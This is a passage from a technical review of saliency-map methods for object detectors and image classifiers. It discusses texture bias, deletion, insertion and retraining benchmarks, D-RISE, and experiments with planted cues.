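|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning parts of objects and short stretches of outline, and that modern training reduces this reliance. But the comparison with texture is less even than it appears in the table. They measured that a bilateral filter at almost the same setting left 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling 6 by 6 patches left only 18% of the shape. Reducing texture may have lowered accuracy less than reducing shape partly because more of the texture remained. Shuffling also creates new edges between patches, which may lower accuracy for reasons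 unrelated to shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the original test's scoring, which divides the number of shape answers by the number of shape and texture answers combined. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right therefore scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's classes as answers, convolutional networks on average named the shape's class for 4% of the pictures, the texture's class for 21%, and neither for most of them.

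The replacement test uses separate pictures for shape and texture, drawn from classes in which one of the two is easy to recognise, such as hourglasses for shape and brain coral for texture. It scores each cue by how high the network ranks the correct class. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test. A value near 0.5 means that the network does about equally well on the two sets, not that it ignores texture. The value also depends on the classes chosen for each set.

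Other studies still find a strong role for texture. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which Hoak and McDaniel gave classifiers pictures of pure texture. The classifiers linked waffled surfaces to waffle irons, as expected, but also polka dots to shower curtains. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks favour texture in a new set of pictures where shape and texture conflict, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Some of the objections to the original test may also apply to this one, since it combines shape and texture in the same picture.

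The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture is therefore now in doubt, but a particular network may still depend on texture. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet50 design relied mostly on shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. All of these measurements come from classifiers. A detector also has to place a box around the object, which may lead it to use outlines, so its reliance on texture needs to be tested separately.

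A saliency map can't be used to distinguish texture from local shape, because both appear in it as fine lines. For example, the stripes of a cat's coat are a texture, but each stripe also has two edges.

### The dog with an imagined tail

The same difficulty affects Padmanabhan and colleagues' account of why EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat. Their explanation is that the detector falsely detected a long tail. They based this on two maps, from guided backpropagation and smoothed integrated gradients, which highlighted parts of the dog and a striped pattern in the background along the edge of its body. They took part of this pattern for the tail, noting that tails are prominent in COCO's cat pictures. They displayed the maps without the photograph underneath to make the tail easier to see, but this also makes it harder to check whether the "tail" is simply one of the stripes.

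The agreement between the two maps adds little evidence, because both methods rely on the ordinary gradient in EfficientDet-D0 and integrated gradients can also copy the stripes from the photograph.

Several other explanations would fit the same maps. Editing the photograph and running the detector again could decide between them. The quantity to watch is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit for the same anchor, called the cat's lead in this table:

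| Possible explanation | Edit | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The detector takes a stripe for a tail | Break the stripe into short pieces with the same colours | The cat's lead shrinks |
| The detector associates striped surfaces with cats | Make the same edit, but keep the pieces striped | The cat's lead stays about the same |
| The detector associates the setting with cats | Keep the dog and the nearby stripes, and replace the rest of the scene | The cat's lead shrinks |
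| The dog itself looks like a cat to the detector | Place the dog on a plain background | The cat's lead stays about the same |
| The stripes appear in the map only because of their contrast | Replace the stripes with their average colour | The cat's lead stays about the same |

More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case several edits would change the lead.

Any edit can introduce new edges or unusual colours that affect the detector, so a fair test needs a control, such as an edit of the same size and contrast in a part of the background that the map does not highlight. Since this is one photograph, even a clear result would explain only one mistake. To show that the detector generally confuses stripes with tails, the researchers would have to add similar stripes beside many dogs.

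### A procedure for telling the sources apart

Four checks, ordered from least to most effort, narrow down where the edges or textures in a detector's map come from. All four should use the same anchor.

1. **Change the target class.** Compute the map for "cat", for "dog" and for an unrelated class such as "car". Lines that stay equally strong in all three maps can't explain why the detector chose "cat". They may still mark something it uses to find objects of any kind, so this check alone does not prove that the method copied them.
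2. **Randomise all the weights.** A regular grid that remains comes from the architecture, and a recognisable picture that remains comes from the photograph. Lines that disappear may still be unrelated to the class.
3. **Compare the map with an edge filter.** Apply the filter to the same photograph and look for edges of equal contrast that the map treats differently. If the map highlights the dog's ear but not an equally sharp table edge within the region that can affect the target score, contrast alone does not account for the highlight. If it highlights both about equally, the edge filter explains the map just as well as the detector does.
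4. **Alter the texture and keep the outline.** Smooth the dog's fur or replace it with other patterns of similar colour and brightness, leave the background untouched, and run the detector again. A large fall in the "dog" logit means that the surface matters. Using several patterns guards against the possibility that one of them, such as elephant skin, pulls the detector towards another class. The reverse edit, which keeps the fur but breaks up the outline, tests for reliance on shape. The two edits are comparable only if they remove similar amounts of each cue, so the strength of each needs measuring as well.

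## Whether the highlighted pixels cause the detection

Painting out the poles in a photograph of skis, leaving the rest unchanged and running the detector again tests whether the detector needs the poles to detect the skis. If the detection disappears, loses confidence or gets a different box, the poles were one of its causes. A gradient map measures the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it can only predict what would happen if the poles were removed.

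Two parts of an image can also each be enough to cause a detection. Suppose a detector reports a sink whenever either the basin or the tap is visible. Painting out only one of them changes nothing, but painting out both ends the detection. An experimenter who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The usual tests of saliency maps therefore remove pixels in increasingly large groups.

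### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes pixels from most to least salient and records the network's output after each step. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the output falls early and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map the output should rise early, so a larger area is better.

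A classifier gives a single probability to record as pixels are removed, but a detector returns a list of boxes that changes, so Padmanabhan and colleagues use two settings in DExT. In the single-box setting, they follow the output box that produced the original detection, whatever its score becomes. In the "realistic" setting, they run the whole detector, including duplicate removal, and look for a detection of the same class whose IoU with the original box exceeds 0.9. If they find none, they set the class probability to zero.

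The two settings can disagree. After a few pixels are removed, a neighbouring anchor with almost the same box may score higher than the original anchor, so the single-box score drops but the final detection remains. The single-box setting is closer to what a gradient map of one anchor explains, while the realistic setting is closer to what a user sees. The limit of 0.9 is also strict. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 6 pixels sideways, its IoU with the original is 0.89 and the detection counts as lost.

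In each setting, DExT tracks seven effects: the class probability, the IoU with the original box, the distance the box moves, and the changes in its width, height, left edge and top edge. Two tests in two settings give 28 measures. The overall ranking uses only class probability and IoU, because both run from 0 to 1, which leaves eight measures. Padmanabhan and colleagues rank the four saliency methods from 1 to 4 on each and add up the ranks.

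### The rankings for three detectors

Each cell gives the published overall rank, followed by the sum of the eight ranks:

| Method | SSD | EfficientDet-D0 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 3; 19 | 3; 21 | 1; 15 |
| Smoothed guided backpropagation | 1; 12 | 2; 16 | 2; 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 4; 32 | 4; 29 | 4; 31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 2; 17 | 1; 14 | 3; 21 |

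(The published table gives integrated gradients a rank of 7 on one SSD measure, which must be a misprint with only four methods. The sum of 32 counts it as a 4.)

For Faster R-CNN, Padmanabhan and colleagues rank guided backpropagation, with a sum of 15, above smoothed guided backpropagation, with a sum of 13. This contradicts their own rule that the method with the lowest sum ranks first. They also describe the rankings as consistent with their user study, but the top method is the same in both only for SSD.

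No method was best on every measure. Each of the three published winners came first on four of its eight measures, and guided backpropagation came last on one of the Faster R-CNN measures. On EfficientDet-D0, the guided methods are really the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad was best there at finding pixels whose deletion lowered the class probability, and the plain gradient was worst. The plain gradient was best for the IoU of the same output box.

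The ranks are also only relative. Areas of 0.200 and 0.201 would get ranks 1 and 2, just as areas of 0.2 and 0.6 would, and the best of four poor methods would still rank first. The comparison includes neither a random order nor an edge filter, so the ranks can't show that any method beats a map made without the detector. When Padmanabhan and colleagues plot the measures for all the detectors together, they find that the methods perform similarly.

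The only consistent result was that integrated gradients came last on all three detectors and improved on each with smoothing. Its poor results are therefore more likely due to speckle than to measuring contributions from a baseline.

Another result casts doubt on how well the maps separate a detector's outputs. For EfficientDet-D0, Padmanabhan and colleagues merged the guided backpropagation map for the class with the maps for the four box coordinates. Deleting pixels in the order given by the merged map lowered the class probability more effectively than deleting them in the order given by the class map alone.

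They also conclude that all the methods explain SSD more faithfully than the other detectors. But a deletion area depends on both the map and how easily the detector fails. If one detector loses its detections after any 5% of the pixels are removed and another after any 20%, even a random map would seem to explain the first one better. Dividing each area by the area from deleting pixels in random order on the same detector would make the comparison fairer.

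### How D-RISE works

Petsiuk and colleagues give the following procedure for a D-RISE map:

1. Make a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and set each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft transitions between cells, and crop it at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by this mask and run the detector on the result.
4. Compare every box the detector proposes with the target detection, and keep the highest similarity.
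5. Repeat with 5,000 masks, and add up the masks, each weighted by its similarity.

The similarity is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

similarity = IoU of the two boxes × cosine similarity of their class probabilities × objectness of the proposed box

For example, an IoU of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7 give a score of 0.50. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a box scores low if either its location or its class is wrong. For detectors without an objectness score, only the first two numbers are multiplied.

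The resulting map ranks pixels by the average effect of hiding them. For one pixel, let V be the average similarity over all the masks that show it and H the average over those that hide it. Half of the masks show the pixel, so the overall average is A = (V + H)/2, and therefore

V − H = 2(V − A)

The D-RISE score is proportional to V, and A is the same for every pixel. Ranking pixels by V therefore gives the same order as ranking them by V − H, the drop in similarity from hiding the pixel. (The soft edges of the masks make this approximate.)

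The drop that D-RISE measures is an average over images in which about half of everything else is hidden too. In the sink example, the detector needs to see only the tap or the basin. It always succeeds when the tap is visible, and succeeds half the time when the tap is hidden, because the basin is visible in half of those masks. D-RISE therefore gives the tap an effect of 0.5, although painting out the tap in the intact photograph has no effect. D-RISE can find causes even when either one is enough without the other, but a highlight does not mean that removing the highlighted object alone would change the detection.

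### A near tie on deletion and a clear loss on insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images, and tracked the same similarity score:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The plain gradient almost matches D-RISE on deletion but falls far behind on insertion. To see how this can happen, suppose an image is divided into ten equal patches, four of which contain a dog, and the detector needs all four to detect it. One map ranks the four dog patches first. Another ranks one dog patch first, then the six background patches, then the rest of the dog. Deleting the top-ranked patch removes the detection under either map, but inserting patches in ranked order restores it after four patches with the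 first map and only after all ten with the second.

With either map, deleting the first patch ends the detection, so both get a perfect deletion score of 0. In the insertion test, the first map restores the detection at the fourth of ten steps, for a score of 0.7, while the second restores it only at the last step, for a score of 0.1. A map can do well on deletion by highlighting just one indispensable part, but doing well on insertion requires highlighting all of them. When either part is enough for a detection, as with the basin and tap, deletion is the harder test.

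The deletion scores are also so low that there is little room for differences between them. If similarity fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, an area of 0.046 would mean that it reached 0 after about 9% of the pixels were deleted. When a detection disappears that quickly, scattered damage may be enough to end it, whether or not the damaged pixels were important.

The comparison also favours D-RISE, because the tests track the same similarity score that its maps explain, while the gradient maps explain only the class probability. The results are good evidence against using a class map to explain a whole detection, but weaker evidence against gradient methods. Gradient maps of the similarity score would be a fairer comparison, although the score's IoU factor has no gradient at the original box.

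Methods that optimise the test score directly now score highest. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe searches for image regions that restore a prediction on their own. The basic version tries every remaining region at each step and adds the one that raises the score most, which takes 2,080 trials for an image with 64 regions. Gu and colleagues tested such searches on classifiers and on language models that accept images. They criticise gradient maps for not directly measuring how regions affect the output. But their own searches get high insertion scores by design, so those scores don't independently confirm that the test measures the right thing.

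### Damaged images

Replacing thousands of pixels in a photograph with grey makes it unlike the detector's training images. If the detection then disappears, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may have failed because the image was so unusual. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) calls this a critical issue, because removing even unimportant pixels can change the output enormously.

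Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much damaging an image reduces a classifier's accuracy, even when the damaged pixels are chosen at random. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which cut a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on damaged photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

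Deletion tests may favor speckled maps because of the edges that deletion creates. Deleting a speckled map's top pixels scatters small, sharp-edged holes over the image, and the first layer's filters respond to every one of them. Deleting the same number of pixels using a smoother map removes a few larger patches and creates fewer new edges. The plain gradient's near tie with D-RISE on deletion could partly come from these extra edges, though Petsiuk and colleagues did not test this.

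### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore included retraining in their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones lack, the new network should do badly. They trained five networks for every method and removal rate, and included two controls that rank pixels without using the original network, one at random and the other with an edge filter.

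The table gives accuracy after the removal of the top 90% of pixels in two datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). A lower value is better for the map:

| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
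| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| Smoothed guided backpropagation | 47.7% | 69.2% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Squared, smoothed guided backpropagation | 5.2% | 25.0% |

Every unsquared method did worse than a random order at this rate. The guided methods did somewhat better at lower rates. With half of the pixels removed, smoothed guided backpropagation did about the same as the random order, with 51.1% for both on Birdsnap and 75.4% against 75.8% on Food-101. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With either guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

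SmoothGrad gave the strangest result. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the remaining 10% held almost all the information the new networks needed. Much of this is because the ranking uses signed values. If four pixels have gradients of 3, 0.1, −0.1 and −4, ranking by signed value puts the pixel with −4 last, although the score is most sensitive to it. Squaring the values puts that pixel first. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone made the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation slightly better than random.

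Most software shows absolute values, so the poor results for signed rankings don't apply directly to the maps people look at. ODSmoothGrad, which averages absolute gradients for detectors, is more similar to the squared variant of SmoothGrad than to the original.

The large improvement came from squaring each noisy copy's gradient before averaging. For a pixel's gradient g,

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

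SmoothGrad keeps only the average of the gradient g. The squared version also rates pixels highly if their gradient changes sign from one noisy copy to the next. VarGrad, which keeps only the variance, did about as well as the squared version. The successful maps therefore show where the score is steep or unstable near the image, while SmoothGrad estimates the slope of the blurred function.

### What retraining measures

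ROAR measures information in the photographs, but a network may use only part of it. For the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow, a correct map highlights the snow. A network retrained on photographs without the snow can learn to recognise the animals instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR would then give the correct map a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, and that accuracy may stay high until every redundant copy of a cue is removed.

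*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) confirmed this by training a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel colours. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the masked images did. This could count against guided backpropagation in particular, because a map that partly copies the photograph leaves holes in the shape of the object.

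*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the network. In the paper's example, an image has two pixels and only the first determines the label. One network relies on the first pixel and another on the second, and a correct map highlights whichever pixel its network uses. A map that always highlights the first pixel is the same for both networks, but it gets the best possible score because ROAR then always removes the informative pixel.

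Blurring a map similarly can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map itself. Song and colleagues nevertheless found that a slight blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the leak through the mask, the blurred map scored better in 78 of 81. Many of the improvements were small.

Removing one compact region of an image lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, since a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. When the rectangle covered 90% of the image, accuracy was 5%.

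That is about as low as the best squared map in the table, although the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared maps tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels spread over the image. Some of the squared maps' advantage may therefore come from their shape. A fair control would be a random map with equally compact patches.

All of these networks were classifiers. A retraining benchmark for detectors would have to score the predicted boxes as well as the classes, and removing pixels in the shape of an object would leave a hole that reveals where the object's edges are.

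### What to put in place of a pixel

If the model is not retrained, the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four replacements on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans: a black value and a white value outside the normal range, the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the deleted patches.

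Black patches made the Grad-CAM map seem almost useless because they damaged the predictions so much that the order of deletion hardly mattered. The deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order. With attention masking, the areas were 0.336 for the same map and 0.512 for a random order. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan, which is less extreme than black, also separated the two clearly, at 0.323 and 0.476.

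Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement. But Grad-CAM and the other leading method never differ by more than 0.01, and their confidence intervals overlap. The evidence that the replacement changes the gap between Grad-CAM and the random order is much stronger.

They also warn that the deletion score depends on the class being explained. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so much of its advantage came from being given the class to explain. Deletion tests of detectors could use the same control, because a guided backpropagation map that barely depends on the class can still score well by highlighting the object.

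The study did not include guided backpropagation or SmoothGrad, and its classifier correctly classified only 57% of the 116 test scans. Convolutional detectors have no direct equivalent of attention masking. An experimenter can instead fill the holes left by removed pixels with blurred or realistically painted content, but realistic content can add new cues.

### A planted dot

A more direct check is to give the detector a known cause for its detections, as Petsiuk and colleagues did by adding coloured dots to COCO images. They placed a blue dot at the top-left corner of the box for fire hydrants and a yellow dot at the top-right corner for stop signs.

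The detector lost accuracy on images without dots, which shows that it had come to rely on the dots to some extent, but it still found most hydrants. A map of an ordinary hydrant detection that does not highlight the dot may therefore be correct. In one test image with a yellow dot, the detector found a real stop sign and also mistook a blue sign below it for a second one. The D-RISE map highlighted the dot for the false detection but not for the real one, as expected if only the false detection depended on the dot.

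The dot affected the shape and position of the predicted box as well as its class. When Petsiuk and colleagues moved the dot from the corner to inside the hydrant's box, the detector predicted a narrower box. The average D-RISE map for hydrants had a bright spot at the top-left corner, which someone who knew nothing about the dots might have noticed.

The paper shows only D-RISE maps for the detector trained with dots, so it is unknown whether plain gradient, guided backpropagation or SmoothGrad maps would have revealed the dot. It also doesn't report how often D-RISE revealed it. The box coordinates would make a particularly good test for gradients. If moving the dot shifts the left edge of the box, a map for that edge should highlight the dot, and a map for the bottom edge should highlight it less.

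### Cues that nobody expects

A cue is easier to spot in a saliency map when the user already knows to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested gradient-based maps of classifiers with planted cues, including cases where the user does not know what to look for. The classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class.

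They first tested whether the cue caused the classification by adding it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, they considered the classifier dependent on the cue. If fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue was added, they considered the classifier normal.

They then gave both kinds of classifier images with the tag, and used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A useful method should score high for the dependent classifier and low for the normal one:

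| Method | Hand X-rays, dependent | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, dependent | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag that the classifier used, but it also had the highest scores for classifiers that ignored the tag. For the dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better when the tag had no influence than when it did. A tag is a small object with sharp edges, so a map can highlight it just because of its contrast. The ideal map is also almost entirely blank, so any map with a clean background gets a higher SSIM.

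A bright tag in one of these maps is a reason to test whether the classifier depends on the tag, for example by covering it, but the map alone is not enough to conclude that it does. None of the methods reliably revealed a dependence on the blurred background, which has no object to highlight.

Users who don't know about the tag may look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. They could still notice a problem if the maps looked unusual. For guided backpropagation, the maps of dependent and normal classifiers on ordinary hand X-rays had an SSIM of 0.75, which Adebayo and colleagues regard as close to high similarity. The maps from the other three methods were less similar, with scores between 0.35 and 0.39, but noise also lowers SSIM, and users can't identify the cue from a difference alone.

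Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that depended on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It was still 3 with the maps when the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The maps made people more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the faulty classifiers. Participants rejected them, with a median answer of 2, only when they had been warned and saw scores for the influence of named concepts, such as the tag, instead of maps.

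*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective. Both papers plant their cues, so neither can show how often maps reveal the accidental cues in a real detector's training data.

### Objects outside the box

Detectors do use accidental cues, some of which lie outside the predicted box. Petsiuk and colleagues found that YOLOv3 linked taps with sinks when they averaged D-RISE maps over all the sinks it detected. The average map showed high saliency above the box. They then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, although it appears above the sink in most photographs. Nobody had planted this cue or looked for it. Averaging revealed the pattern, which might have seemed like an oddity in a single map.

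An object's surroundings can affect its predicted box as well as its class. In another example, YOLOv3 drew too large a box around an umbrella. Petsiuk and colleagues subtracted the D-RISE map for the correct box from the one for the predicted box, and the difference highlighted the handle. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that deleting pixels in one part of an image can make boxes appear or disappear elsewhere, so their tests have to track a particular box.

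Unlike the pointing game, deletion and insertion tests can give a map credit for finding the tap.

D-RISE's evidence for the tap comes from images in which about half of the basin is usually hidden too, so the tap may matter only when the basin is partly hidden. Painting out the tap in photographs where the whole basin is visible would test whether the detection depends on the tap there too. Painting out an equally large piece of the wall would control for the effect of altering the image.
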